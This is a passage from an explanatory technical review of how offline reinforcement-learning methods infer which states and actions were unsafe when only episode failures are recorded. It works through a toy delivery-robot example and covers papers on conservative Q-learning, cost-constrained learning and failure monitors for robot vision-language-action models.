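# Identifying unsafe behaviour from failure outcomes in offline reinforcement-learning data

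## Recorded episodes, failed endings and missing safety labels

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from a fixed set of recorded episodes, with no further trials. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system repeatedly acts, observes the result and adjusts. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in their tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this process is often too expensive or too dangerous. Letting a half-trained program treat patients would be dangerous, for example, but a program can learn from the years of treatment histories that hospitals already hold.

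Such recordings usually show how each episode ended, such as whether a car crashed, a patient died or a walking robot fell over. They much more rarely show which earlier step was dangerous. Identifying unsafe behaviour from failure outcomes means working backwards from a bad ending to judge the states and actions that came before it.

### A robot, a wet ramp and ten episodes

A *state* is the situation at one moment, and an *action* is what the system does in it. A *policy*, written $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. Each action leads to a next state $s'$, drawn from transition probabilities $T(s'|s,a)$, and to a *reward*, a number that scores the step. This setup is called a Markov decision process; "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

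A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of states and actions in one episode, and a *segment* is a consecutive part of a trajectory. The *behaviour policy* is whatever chose the recorded actions, which could be people, a hand-written controller, an earlier learned system, or a mixture of these.

Suppose a delivery robot begins every trip in a state called "start". The action "go" takes it to the state "ramp", a wet slope, where it chooses the action "slow" or "fast". Its log contains ten episodes.

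| Trajectory | Episodes | Ending |
|---|---|---|
| start, go; ramp, slow | 4 | goal |
| start, go; ramp, fast | 3 | goal |
| start, go; ramp, fast; skid, slow | 3 | crash |

Two facts about the robot's world can't be learned from the ten recorded episodes. At "skid", both actions end in a crash, but the robot only ever tried "slow" there. "Start" has a second action, "shortcut", which crashes every time and which the robot never took in these episodes. *Coverage* usually means how much of the relevant range of states and actions the data contains, and here it is poor in the two places where it matters. States and actions unlike the recorded data are *out-of-distribution*, and learned estimates about them are unreliable.

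### What a value function estimates

Most of the methods in this field rest on a *value function*. $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the total future reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on; $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the same quantity with the first action also left to the policy. The Bellman equation ties each value to the next one. In words, the value of an action is the reward it brings at once plus the average value of wherever it leads, shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

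$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(\cdot|s,a),\;a'\sim\pi(\cdot|s')}\left[Q^{\pi}(s',a')\right]$$

The robot receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, with $\gamma = 1$. All four "slow" trips down the ramp reached the goal, so $Q(\text{ramp},\text{slow}) = 1$. Three of the six "fast" trips reached the goal and the other three went into the skid, where the only logged action led to a crash, so $Q(\text{ramp},\text{fast}) = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5$. The robot took the ramp slowly on four of the ten trips, so the value of the ramp under the behaviour policy is $0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.7$, which matches the seven episodes in ten that ended at the goal.

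That calculation describes only what the robot already did. To find a better policy, the Q-learning algorithm replaces the average over next actions with a maximum, so each value assumes the robot takes the best available action from then on. Taking this maximum causes problems in offline learning.

### Why estimates for unrecorded actions go wrong

The maximum is taken over every action, including those that don't appear in the data. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named the resulting mistake *extrapolation error* in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. They proved that, for problems small enough to keep all the values in a table, Q-learning on fixed data converges to the optimal values for an environment that differs from the real one. In that environment, any unrecorded action ends the episode immediately and gives a reward equal to its initial value in the table.

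Suppose every entry in the robot's table starts at 0.9. Training on the log lowers $Q(\text{skid},\text{slow})$ to 0 but never updates $Q(\text{skid},\text{fast})$. The maximum over actions at the skid is therefore still 0.9, which makes the skid look almost harmless. This error carries back to the ramp, where $Q(\text{ramp},\text{fast})$ becomes $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.95$ when the true value is 0.5. If the entries start at 1.1 instead, "fast" scores 1.05 at the ramp, which is higher than "slow", and "go" also gets a value of 1.05. "Shortcut" is still at 1.1, so the learned policy takes the shortcut and crashes on every trip.

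A careful programmer would choose a starting value lower than 1.1, since no trip can earn more than 1. But most systems in use are neural networks, which have no table of starting values to set. They estimate the values of unrecorded pairs from recorded pairs that look similar. Some of these estimates are too high and others too low, and taking the maximum favours the ones that are too high. A robot learning online would try the shortcut, crash and lower its estimate, but a robot learning offline can't try the shortcut, so it never gets this correction.

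Fujimoto and his co-authors showed how severe this problem can be on Hopper, a simulated hopping robot. They trained two copies of one algorithm at the same time on the same stream of data, but only one copy chose the actions. The copy that did not choose actions did far worse in every trial. When they trained the learner on an expert's data instead, it soon came to favour actions the expert never took, and its value estimates diverged.

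Unfamiliar states add to the problem. Levine and colleagues describe a learner that is given the correct action for every recorded state, which real offline data seldom includes. If the learner errs at rate $\varepsilon$ on states like the recorded ones, its mistakes over an episode of $H$ steps can still grow as $H^2\varepsilon$, because one mistake may lead to a state unlike any in the data, and the learner may then keep making mistakes for the rest of the episode. If it can also collect states from its own behaviour and get the correct actions for them, the growth is only $H\varepsilon$.

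### Pessimism

There are two common responses. One is to keep the learned policy close to actions that appear in the data, which is what Fujimoto and his co-authors did. The other is *pessimism*: mark down the value of poorly supported actions, so that ignorance looks bad instead of attractive. The best-known example is conservative Q-learning, from Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In its simplest form the algorithm looks for the values that minimise

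$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\mu}\left[Q(s,a)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\left(Q(s,a)-\hat{\mathcal{B}}^{\pi}Q(s,a)\right)^2\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset and $\hat{\mathcal{B}}^{\pi}Q$ is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, computed from recorded steps. The second term is ordinary value learning. The first pushes down the values of actions drawn from a distribution $\mu$, typically the actions that the policy under training favours, and $\alpha$ sets how hard it pushes.

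In a table of values, setting the derivative to zero leaves each entry at its Bellman target minus $\alpha\,\mu(a|s)/\hat{\pi}_{\beta}(a|s)$, where $\hat{\pi}_{\beta}(a|s)$ is the share of visits to $s$ in which the behaviour policy chose $a$. If $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\mu$ is split evenly between the two actions at the ramp, "slow" loses 0.125 and "fast" loses about 0.083. The safer action gets the larger penalty only because the robot chose it less often. "Shortcut" has a recorded share of zero, so no data counteracts the penalty, and if $\mu$ gives it any weight, its value keeps falling for as long as training continues.

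Kumar and his co-authors prove that with a large enough $\alpha$, and barring a small chance of an unlucky sample, the learned values never exceed the true ones. A less conservative version adds back the value of recorded actions and guarantees only that the policy's average value in each recorded state is not an overestimate. For simplicity, the proofs assume that every action appears in the data for every recorded state, which is not true of "shortcut".

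In practice, a pessimistic robot would probably still avoid the shortcut, since missing data and danger call for the same caution here. But pessimism responds to missing data rather than to danger, so the robot would avoid the shortcut just as firmly if it were a dry, empty corridor.

Too much conservatism also hurts performance. In *Minari*, Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) reran six offline algorithms on rebuilt versions of standard datasets, scoring random behaviour as 0 and an expert reference as 100. On tasks that steer a four-legged robot through mazes, conservative Q-learning averaged 31.9, plain imitation of the data 47.0, and the best of the six methods 72.8. In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) try to reduce excess conservatism by estimating values over several recorded steps at once, which pulls the estimates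 towards the value of the behaviour policy.

### Safety as a cost with a budget

So far a crash has been nothing worse than a missed reward. Safety research usually wants it on a separate account, since otherwise a large enough bonus for speed could pay for any number of crashes. The standard device is the *constrained Markov decision process*. It adds a cost function $c(s,a)$, which attaches a number to each step to record a safety violation, and a budget $\kappa$. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the goal as

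$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[R(\tau)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[C(\tau)\right]\le\kappa$$

where $R(\tau)$ and $C(\tau)$ are the total reward and total cost of a trajectory $\tau$. A common way to solve the problem is to maximise $R - \lambda C$ and adjust the weight $\lambda$ until the policy fits the budget.

The budget applies to the average, so individual episodes may exceed it. For example, a step that ends in a crash might count as 1 and every other step as 0. If the robot takes "fast" at the ramp with probability $p$, then, going by the log, it will crash on $p/2$ of its trips. A budget of 0.1 therefore permits "fast" on up to one trip in five. Offline versions also limit how far the policy may stray from the behaviour policy, as in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (Gong, Kumar and Varakantham,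 2025).

All of this assumes that someone can supply $c$ for every recorded step. Whether they can depends heavily on where the recordings came from, as three widely used collections show.

DSRL, a benchmark built by Liu and his co-authors, records a cost for every step because the simulator can compute one. It contains over 75,000 trajectories from 38 simulated tasks, which range from small robots dodging hazards to self-driving cars. The team generated the data by training policies under a range of cost budgets, so it includes both cautious and reckless trajectories.

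*D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) has rewards but no explicit safety constraints. It includes mazes, walking robots, a simulated hand, a kitchen and driving tasks, typically with a million recorded steps per dataset. The actions come from planners, human demonstrators and partly trained policies. In November 2026, Younis and colleagues still called it the default benchmark for offline learning, and they regenerated it because the original depends on unmaintained software.

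*MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes intensive care records from one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. The records cover 38,597 adult patients and 49,785 admissions, 11.5% of which ended with the patient's death in hospital. The MIMIC-III database includes drugs, procedures, laboratory results, roughly hourly vital signs and dates of death, but it does not label which treatments were mistakes.

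### When only the ending is on record

The hospital's situation is typical outside simulators. Its records give each trajectory a single *outcome label*, which shows whether it ended in failure. A constrained method needs something closer to a *step label*, which marks or scores how unsafe one state or state-action pair is.

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) defines *termination* as an ending that depends on the state reached, such as a goal or a crash. *Truncation* is an ending imposed from outside, usually by a time limit, when the episode could have continued. Labels that confuse truncation with failure will mislead any model trained on them. A *failed terminal state* is one that ends an episode because something went wrong. The robot's log has one such state, "crash".

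Researchers could pay people to write the missing step labels, but *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) calls dense labels prohibitively expensive, and the arithmetic supports this. At one second per step, labelling a D4RL-sized dataset of a million steps would take 278 hours, or about seven working weeks. MIMIC-III averages 4,579 charted observations per admission, or well over 200 million in total. Labelling would also take much longer than one second per step. To call a dose of a drug unsafe, a doctor has to judge what would have happened without it, and for a very sick patient that may be impossible to know.

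In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) trace the difficulty to an earlier step, writing a cost function that people should trust. Instead of a cost function, their method uses comparisons of which of two short clips looks safer, and yes-or-no labels for whether each of 200 sampled trajectories went over budget. In their experiments, the benchmark's own cost function supplied both kinds of label, so the results don't yet show how well the method works when people make labelling mistakes.

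Failures, by contrast, tend to get recorded anyway. A collision sensor trips, a hospital records a death, or a supervisor presses the stop button. Gelo and colleagues use stop signals like these, one per unsafe trajectory, and note that the signal doesn't directly show which earlier actions led to the violation. It may still be the only safety information available, since a hospital, for example, can't deliberately give patients bad treatments to find out what is dangerous.

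*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) makes a more positive case for learning from failures, using records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It argues that finding the best treatment requires knowing how every alternative would have turned out, which limited records can't provide. Advising against a treatment requires only enough similar cases in which it went badly. On this view, bad endings are useful even where the data is too thin to support a full treatment policy.

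In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) analysed how much data a learner needs when it sees only the outcome of each trajectory, given as a single unbiased measure of the total reward, instead of a reward at every step. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy over episodes of $H$ steps, the learner can need a number of trajectories that grows as $H^4/\varepsilon^2$, even with good coverage and no randomness in the transitions. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, doubling the episode length multiplies this number by sixteen.

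Their second result is more worrying for safety. If a trajectory counts as a success only when every step succeeds, as it does when the criterion is "nothing went wrong at any point", any offline learner may need on the order of $2^H$ trajectories, or about a million for episodes of twenty steps. These are worst cases, though, built so that the outcome gives as little information as possible about the steps. The robot's log is much easier to learn from, since its crashes all pass through a state that the successful trips never visit.

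### Which steps were unsafe?

Each of the robot's three failed episodes consists of the same three steps: "go" at the start, "fast" on the ramp and "slow" in the skid. Every successful episode also began with "go", and three of them also took the ramp fast. "Slow" in the skid came immediately before each crash, but the robot had no better option by then. The shortcut, the most dangerous action available, appears in no episode. Researchers have taken four positions on which of these steps a system should call unsafe.

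1. Label the steps that lead up to a failure, on the assumption that whatever went wrong probably went wrong shortly before the end.
2. Label only what makes failure unavoidable, meaning the steps that lead into a dead-end, a state from which failure follows whatever the system does next.
3. Infer each step's share of the blame by comparing many trajectories, as *SafeMIL* (2025) and *OSIL* (2026) do when they learn a cost function from trajectories marked as non-preferred.
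4. Treat the recorded failures as an incomplete sample of the possible ones, and look beyond them for dangers that no episode contains.

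## Labelling the steps that lead up to a failure

The simplest way to get step labels from an outcome label is to copy it to every step. Every step of a failed trajectory gets a 1 for "unsafe", every step of a successful trajectory gets a 0, and a classifier learns to predict the label from the state and action. A common variant gives the 1 only to the last $K$ steps before the failure. Some researchers set $K$ to 100.

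This mislabels some steps, since the delivery robot did nothing wrong by leaving the start. But the rule works on any log that records how trajectories end, and it needs neither annotators nor a cost function. The errors also partly cancel, because a harmless step usually appears in successful trajectories too, where it is labelled 0. The classifier is therefore trained on both labels for that step and outputs a value between them.

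Where it lands follows from the training loss. Let $y_i$ be 1 if trajectory $i$ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let $f_\theta(s,a)$ be the classifier's output, a number between 0 and 1. The usual loss is binary cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i\sum_t\Big[y_i\log f_\theta(s_{i,t},a_{i,t}) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-f_\theta(s_{i,t},a_{i,t})\big)\Big]$$

Suppose a state-action pair occurs $n_F$ times in failed trajectories and $n_S$ times in successful ones. If the classifier has a separate entry for each pair, setting the derivative to zero gives

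$$f(s,a) = \frac{n_F}{n_F+n_S}$$

which is the failure rate among the logged visits to that pair. In the robot's log, "go" scores 3/10, "fast" on the ramp 3/6, "slow" on the ramp 0/4 and "slow" in the skid 3/3.

These are the behaviour policy's values from the previous section, each subtracted from 1. So copying outcomes onto steps estimates how often the behaviour policy goes on to fail after each step, not which step was at fault.

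That is the right quantity to estimate if the same robot will keep driving the same way and a supervisor only wants an alarm, but it can mislead if the aim is to learn a better policy. "Go" has a risk of 0.3 only because the robot so often drove fast afterwards. If the robot always took the ramp slowly, the risk would be zero. "Shortcut" gets no score, because no trajectory contains it.

### How far back to mark

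The table shows the share of visits that each version of the rule labels unsafe, if steps before the window get a 0.

| Step | Last step ($K=1$) | Last two steps ($K=2$) | Whole trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| start, go | 0/10 | 0/10 | 3/10 |
| ramp, fast | 0/6 | 3/6 | 3/6 |
| ramp, slow | 0/4 | 0/4 | 0/4 |
| skid, slow | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |

With $K=1$, the rule marks only the step in the skid, when the robot could no longer avoid the crash, and it labels driving fast on a wet ramp as safe. With $K=2$ the labels look sensible, but only because the skid lasted one step, which we had to know to choose $K$. If the skid had lasted five steps, the last two would both fall inside it and "fast" would again count as safe. Leaving the earlier steps out of training, instead of labelling them 0, doesn't fix the problem with a short window either, because "fast" would then appear only in the three successful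 trips and the classifier would score it 0/3.

A short window misses earlier causes, but lengthening it marks more steps that had nothing to do with the failure. No single window length $K$ suits a log in which some failures develop in one step and others over fifty.

### Risk that rises towards the end

Giving successful steps a 0 is also questionable, because a step that went well ten times may go badly on the eleventh. Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, avoid naming any safe steps. They train a classifier $F$ to tell steps in unsafe trajectories from steps drawn at random out of all trajectories, safe and unsafe together. Its ideal output is

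$$F(s,a) = \frac{p(s,a|y=1)\,p(y=1)}{p(s,a|y=1)\,p(y=1)+p(s,a)}$$

and Bayes' theorem then turns this into the risk, $p(y=1|s,a) = F/(1-F)$. They limit $F$ to at most 0.5 so that the risk can't exceed 1.

Of the 23 steps in the robot's log, six are "fast", and three of those are in a failed trajectory. The contrastive version therefore gives $F = 3/(3+6) = 1/3$ and a risk of 1/2. This matches the plain classifier's result because both estimate the same failure rate, but the contrastive version needs no list of safe steps.

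Zhang and Guo use the risk in two ways. They stop an episode once the risk passes a threshold $\eta$, and they subtract $\lambda$ times the risk from the reward. To work out how large $\lambda$ has to be, they assume that along any trajectory that ends in an unsafe state, the risk rises linearly with time. An episode of $H$ steps that begins with risk $p_0$ then crosses the threshold at about step

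$$T = \left\lfloor\frac{\eta-p_0}{1-p_0}\,H\right\rfloor$$

For a 100-step episode with $p_0 = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.5$, that is step 44.

Risk might rise linearly during a slow deterioration, but before a collision it usually stays low and then jumps. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound that Zhang and Guo derive requires the penalty $\lambda$ to exceed about 4.6 if the risk crosses the threshold at step 44, but about 67 if it crosses only five steps before the end. In the second case, a penalty chosen on the linear assumption would be about fifteen times too small to satisfy their bound.

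In four simulated robot tasks, the method did about as well as a leading method that learns a model of the environment, and better than methods that don't learn one. But the robot kept collecting data during training, so new experience could correct a bad risk estimate, which can't happen with a fixed log.

### Sorting whole trajectories

Gong and colleagues train the policy directly on good and bad trajectories, without step labels, using a method called TraC. They first divide the dataset by total cost, counting a trajectory as safe if it stayed within budget. The safe trajectories with the highest rewards form the desirable set. The undesirable set contains every unsafe trajectory plus the safe ones with the lowest rewards. Every unsafe trajectory gets a weight of 1, regardless of its reward, while a safe trajectory gets a weight between 0.5 and 1 that depends on its reward.

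TraC then scores a trajectory by how much likelier the new policy $\pi$ makes its actions than a reference policy, which imitates the whole dataset:

$$\psi(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t\alpha\log\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t|s_t)}$$

Training adjusts $\pi$ so that this score separates the two sets. With $y_\tau = 1$ now meaning desirable, $w_\tau$ the trajectory's weight and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes the score into the range 0 to 1, the loss is

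$$-\mathbb{E}_\tau\big[\lambda_d w_\tau y_\tau\log\sigma(\psi(\tau)) + \lambda_u w_\tau(1-y_\tau)\log(1-\sigma(\psi(\tau)))\big]$$

Gong and colleagues argue that judging the whole sequence keeps information that per-step cost limits discard. On 38 tasks from the DSRL benchmark, TraC earned higher rewards than competing methods and stayed within its budget more often.

Every step of an unsafe trajectory still gets some of the blame. Each of the robot's three crashes makes "go" less likely along with "fast", and the only other action at the start is "shortcut". The successful trips make "go" more likely, so the outcome depends on how $\lambda_d$ and $\lambda_u$ balance the two sets. A developer who increased the weight on unsafe trajectories to make the robot more careful could push it towards "shortcut", the one action that always crashes.

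In *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead use collision data only to train the value estimates. They reason that a collision shows where danger lies but gives no example worth copying. The policy therefore copies actions only from successful episodes, favouring actions with high estimated value.

The robot's log shows why the second restriction helps. The paper's offline algorithm, implicit Q-learning, trains the policy to copy each recorded action with a weight of $\exp(\beta A)$, where $A$ is how much better the action is than the state's estimated value. That weight is never zero, so the policy also copies bad actions, but with less weight. With the paper's settings and the robot's true values, the policy would still drive fast on the ramp about 48% of the time if it copied from all ten trips, compared with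 31% if it copied only from the seven successful ones.

They trained on 200,000 simulated samples, a tenth of them from collisions, and tested in three simulated rooms.

| Training method | Collisions | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions train values only | 10.89% | 85.33% |
| Same algorithm, successes only | 12.33% | 83.27% |
| Plain imitation of successes | 13.11% | 82.22% |
| Same algorithm, all data mixed | 14.80% | 80.80% |

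Adding failures carelessly gave worse results than leaving them out. Using them well improved results by a smaller margin, 1.4 percentage points over training on successes only, and each method's results varied by 1.6 to 3.7 points from run to run. The ordering of the methods is plausible, but I wouldn't put much weight on the exact gap.

Collisions made up 10% of the data but only 1.5% of each batch used for value training, because Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid an overcautious robot. With this sampling, if half of a step's recorded visits led to a collision, only about 12% would appear to. The value estimates can still rank steps by danger, but they can no longer be read as failure rates.

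### One label per run for robot monitors

The case for copying outcomes is strongest in monitoring, where the policy being monitored is the one that produced the log. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) presents such a monitor for vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models succeed on 80–90% of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30–60% at new ones. At each step, the monitor computes a failure score from the model's internal activity. Training it requires only one label per run.

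One version of the monitor uses a network with memory and the cross-entropy loss given above. The other scores each step separately, with an output $\sigma(g(e_\tau))$ between 0 and 1 for the internal activity $e_\tau$, and adds up the outputs so far to get the score $s_t$. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i\Big[y_i\sum_t(t-s_t) + (1-y_i)\sum_t s_t\Big]$$

Because the loss is linear in each step's output, the best output for a recurring step is 0 or 1, rather than its failure rate. The choice works like a weighted vote among the trajectories containing that step. Earlier steps get more weight because each output also enters every later score. On the robot's log, "go" would get a 0, by 14 votes to 9. "Fast" would get a 1, by 6 votes to 3, even though half of the fast trips ended well, because the trips that crashed lasted longer.

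Gu and colleagues kept some tasks out of training to test whether the monitor had learned something general about failing. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random failed run scores higher than a random successful run, so guessing would give 50%. Averaged over four simulated combinations of model and benchmark, the version that scores steps separately reached 81.4% on tasks it had trained on and 78.0% on unseen ones. The version with memory reached 82.3% and 77.0%. The best alternative on unseen tasks reached 73.9%. It compared each step with stored steps from successful and failed runs, so it also relied on run labels copied to individual steps.

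Scores varied widely around the averages. On unseen tasks, the first version scored about 73% for two of the combinations and 80% and 85% for the other two. It again outperformed the alternatives on a real robot arm, tested on 13 tasks with 30 successes and 30 failures each. So a monitor can learn something that carries over to new tasks even from very coarse labels.

However, this measure uses the highest score in a run, so it doesn't test whether the monitor picks out the right steps. A monitor that detected a dropped pot only long after it hit the floor could still get a perfect result. Gu and colleagues also marked by hand when each failure began, and found that their monitor could often raise an accurate alarm early in the run, potentially before the failure began. Their alarm threshold has a statistical guarantee against false alarms on tasks like those used to set it, but no such guarantee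 against missed failures.

### Harmless steps in failed episodes

In *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification*, Irpan, Rao and colleagues (2019) explain precisely what is wrong with copying the outcome to every step before it. They consider tasks whose only reward comes at the end, 1 for success and 0 for failure. They call a state-action pair *feasible* if the best possible policy would still have some chance of success after it, and *catastrophic* if even that policy would have none.

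If an episode succeeded, every step in it must have been feasible, because the best possible policy does at least as well as the policy that produced the log. A failed episode doesn't show whether any given step was feasible, because the first steps may have been fine and bad luck or a later mistake may have ruined the episode.

The successful trips in the robot's log prove that "go" and both actions on the ramp are feasible, but labelling whole trajectories marks "go" and "fast" unsafe three times each. Only "slow" in the skid can't be classified from the log. It is catastrophic, but proving that would require data on other actions in the skid, and the robot never tried any.

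Irpan and colleagues point out that this is a *positive-unlabelled* problem, in which some examples certainly belong to one class and the rest are an unknown mixture. Here the confirmed class is the feasible steps. Suppose a value function approves some steps as feasible and rejects others, and write $\ell = 1$ for each step it approves. The worrying errors are catastrophic steps that it approves. Nobody can count those directly, but if a share $p$ of all steps is feasible, then

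$$(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[\ell\,|\,\text{catastrophic}] = \mathbb{E}[\ell] - p\,\mathbb{E}[\ell\,|\,\text{feasible}]$$

and the right-hand side needs only the whole log and the confirmed steps, provided that the confirmed steps are typical of feasible ones.

For example, suppose a value function approves 80% of all steps and 95% of the steps in successful episodes. If 80% of steps are feasible, it wrongly approves $0.80 - 0.80\times0.95 = 4\%$ of all steps. If only 75% are feasible, it wrongly approves almost 9%. The error rate therefore depends heavily on $p$, the fraction of steps that are feasible, which the log doesn't record. Irpan and colleagues set $p = 1$, reasoning that an ideal expert takes only feasible steps. In a log with many crashes, $p$ can't be 1, but they only want to rank value functions without running them on a robot, and for this purpose their method worked better than the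 existing methods they compared. Their tests included picking up real objects with policies trained in simulation.

Contrastive risk prediction does the opposite. Zhang and Guo treat the steps of failed trajectories as the confirmed class and all other steps as the mixture. This works for estimating how often the behaviour policy fails, but not for finding the steps that doom an episode, because, by Irpan's argument, failed trajectories can also include steps that did not doom the episode.

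But a step can be feasible and still be very unsafe. Driving fast down the wet ramp is feasible, even though the robot crashes half the time. Irpan and colleagues' guarantee has the same weakness. They prove that a policy's success rate over $T$ steps is at least $1 - T(\epsilon + c)$, where $\epsilon$ is its average rate of catastrophic actions and $c$ is the largest chance that bad luck turns a feasible step into a hopeless state. A robot that always drives fast has $\epsilon = 0$, but $c = 0.5$ and $T = 3$, so the guarantee is a success rate of at least −0.5. The crude classifier's 3/6 is a much more useful warning about driving fast down the ramp than the label "feasible".

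### Marking where the failure began

If harmless steps are the problem, an obvious remedy is to find the first step at which each episode has gone wrong. Three papers from autumn 2026 mark this step, the *failure onset*, for robot arms. It may come well before the episode ends.

Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, object that *SAFE* treats the normal opening of a failed run as failure. They watched 1,500 simulated runs frame by frame and marked the moment the robot clearly departed from its task. They labelled steps from then on as failure and earlier steps as normal. Labelling every step with the run's outcome would also miss the failure steps in some successful runs, which fall between a mistake and the recovery from it.

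Their detector reduces the labelling work by training on onset labels for only 15% of the available runs. It first learns from signs of trouble that can be detected automatically, such as a frozen arm, wild movements or successive plans that contradict each other. People then label only the runs for which its predictions are least certain.

The area under the ROC curve can also be calculated over single steps instead of whole runs. The better version of FailureSpot scored 90.5% on that measure for unseen tasks with a robot model called π0, against 76.6% for *SAFE*. With a second model, π0-FAST, it scored 85.8% against 81.9%. With a third, OpenVLA, *SAFE* scored slightly higher, at 67.7% against 66.5%.

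The simple rule looks better in their control experiments than in the headline numbers. A detector of the same kind trained only on the 15% of precise labels scored 61.8% on π0, well below *SAFE* with a coarse label for every run, so many coarse labels worked better than a few precise ones. Pretraining on copied outcomes and then adding the onset labels gave 80.1%, so most of the remaining gain came from the automatic signs of trouble. Used alone, however, those signs ranked π0's steps worse than chance, at 30.7%, and it is unclear why they make such a good starting point.

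In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead suspected the steps after the onset. They argued that these steps teach a detector to recognise a run that has already failed rather than one that is about to fail. They trained the same detector, VLA-TuG, with each of four labelling rules and measured the percentage of failures it caught at or before the onset, averaged over false-alarm rates of up to 40%. Random alarms would score about 20% at best. The results below are for unseen tasks, which become less similar to the training tasks from left to right.

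| Steps of a failed run marked unsafe | New task | New combination | New skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| All up to the onset; later steps left out | 40.2 | 47.0 | 39.0 |
| Last 2.4 seconds before the onset; later steps left out | 39.9 | 36.6 | 25.5 |
| All steps | 38.4 | 31.3 | 21.6 |
| From 2.4 seconds before the onset to the end | 31.3 | 25.0 | 17.0 |

The top and third rows differ only in the steps after the failure, and including those steps lowered results by up to 17 points. The top two rows differ only in the opening steps of the run, and marking those apparently harmless steps as unsafe improved the results. In this experiment, copying outcomes therefore did harm mainly through the steps after the failure. In a second, smaller set of tests, the differences were mostly within the noise.

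This doesn't quite refute Ma and colleagues, because the two teams score early alarms differently. Podolinsky and colleagues count any alarm in a failed run as a success, which favours a detector trained to flag the opening steps, whereas Ma and colleagues count every alarm before the onset as a mistake. The opening may also contain real information about the risk of failure. In one of the VLA-TuG test sets, the robot's camera is obstructed in half of the runs, and a detector can pick this up from the first frame. A robot with a blocked view is more likely to fail, so a high score at the first step isn't necessarily a labelling error if the score is meant to estimate the failure rate.

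The results also show that a fixed window can miss the start of a failure by a wide margin. In the largest VLA-TuG test set, the most common failure was going for the wrong object, which began on average 5.8 seconds into the run. Runs that failed only because they were too slow lasted 60 seconds. If a wrong-object run also continues to the time limit, a window covering its last few seconds includes only what happened after the mistake.

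Onset labels have become cheap. Podolinsky and colleagues used Gemini, Google's AI model, to mark the moment of failure in each video, which cost about one cent per failed run and under $50 for the whole project. To test whether errors in these times mattered, they moved every onset later by one and two seconds. The ranking of methods didn't change on the largest test set, but on a real robot, where VLA-TuG led by less than a point, a one-second shift put *SAFE* ahead.

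Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldGuide*, also used an AI model to mark onsets, and checked a random sample by hand. They told the model to give its best estimate when the moment was somewhat unclear, so an onset time may be much less certain than it looks. They then matched each successful segment with a failed segment from the same task that was close to the onset and looked as similar as possible. Training pushed the predicted futures of the two segments apart. When the segments look almost the same, any remaining difference between them is more likely to matter.

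After this training, a simple classifier using the model's predictions on held-out runs separated failing from successful segments near the failure with an area under the ROC curve of 0.85, up from 0.75. Early in the run, the figure fell from 0.63 to 0.60, as would be expected if good and bad runs begin with similar steps.

The results depended heavily on which failures were compared with the successes. On a set of two-armed robot tasks, the full method raised the policy's success rate from 80.1% to 85.7%. When the researchers paired successes with random failures of the same task, the rate was 78.3%, lower than with no failure data. Random pairs differ in layout and progress as well as outcome, and the model apparently learned the differences in layout and progress instead.

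All three methods require a person or a model to identify when the failure starts. That is reasonable for a dropped pot, but a hospital record has no point at which the treatment visibly goes wrong.

Even with video, someone must still choose which steps to mark. A person watching the delivery robot would probably put the onset at the skid, where the trouble first shows. FailureSpot marks steps from the onset onwards, which here gives the same labels as $K=1$, so "fast" counts as safe. VLA-TuG marks every step up to the onset, which gives the same labels as marking the whole trajectory, so "go" counts as unsafe too. Neither set of labels records that the failure was still avoidable at the top of the ramp but not once the robot was skidding.

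## Labelling only what makes failure unavoidable

Some methods label a state unsafe only if it is a dead-end, meaning a state from which failure can no longer be avoided. They judge an action by how likely it is to lead to a dead-end. In the robot's world, the skid is the only dead-end, and "fast" is dangerous because it leads there half the time.

Copying outcomes onto steps gave "go" a risk of 0.3, because the robot often drove fast afterwards. A dead-end label has to ignore such habits and depend on the best action the robot could have taken next. The log may not contain that action, which causes most of the problems with these labels.

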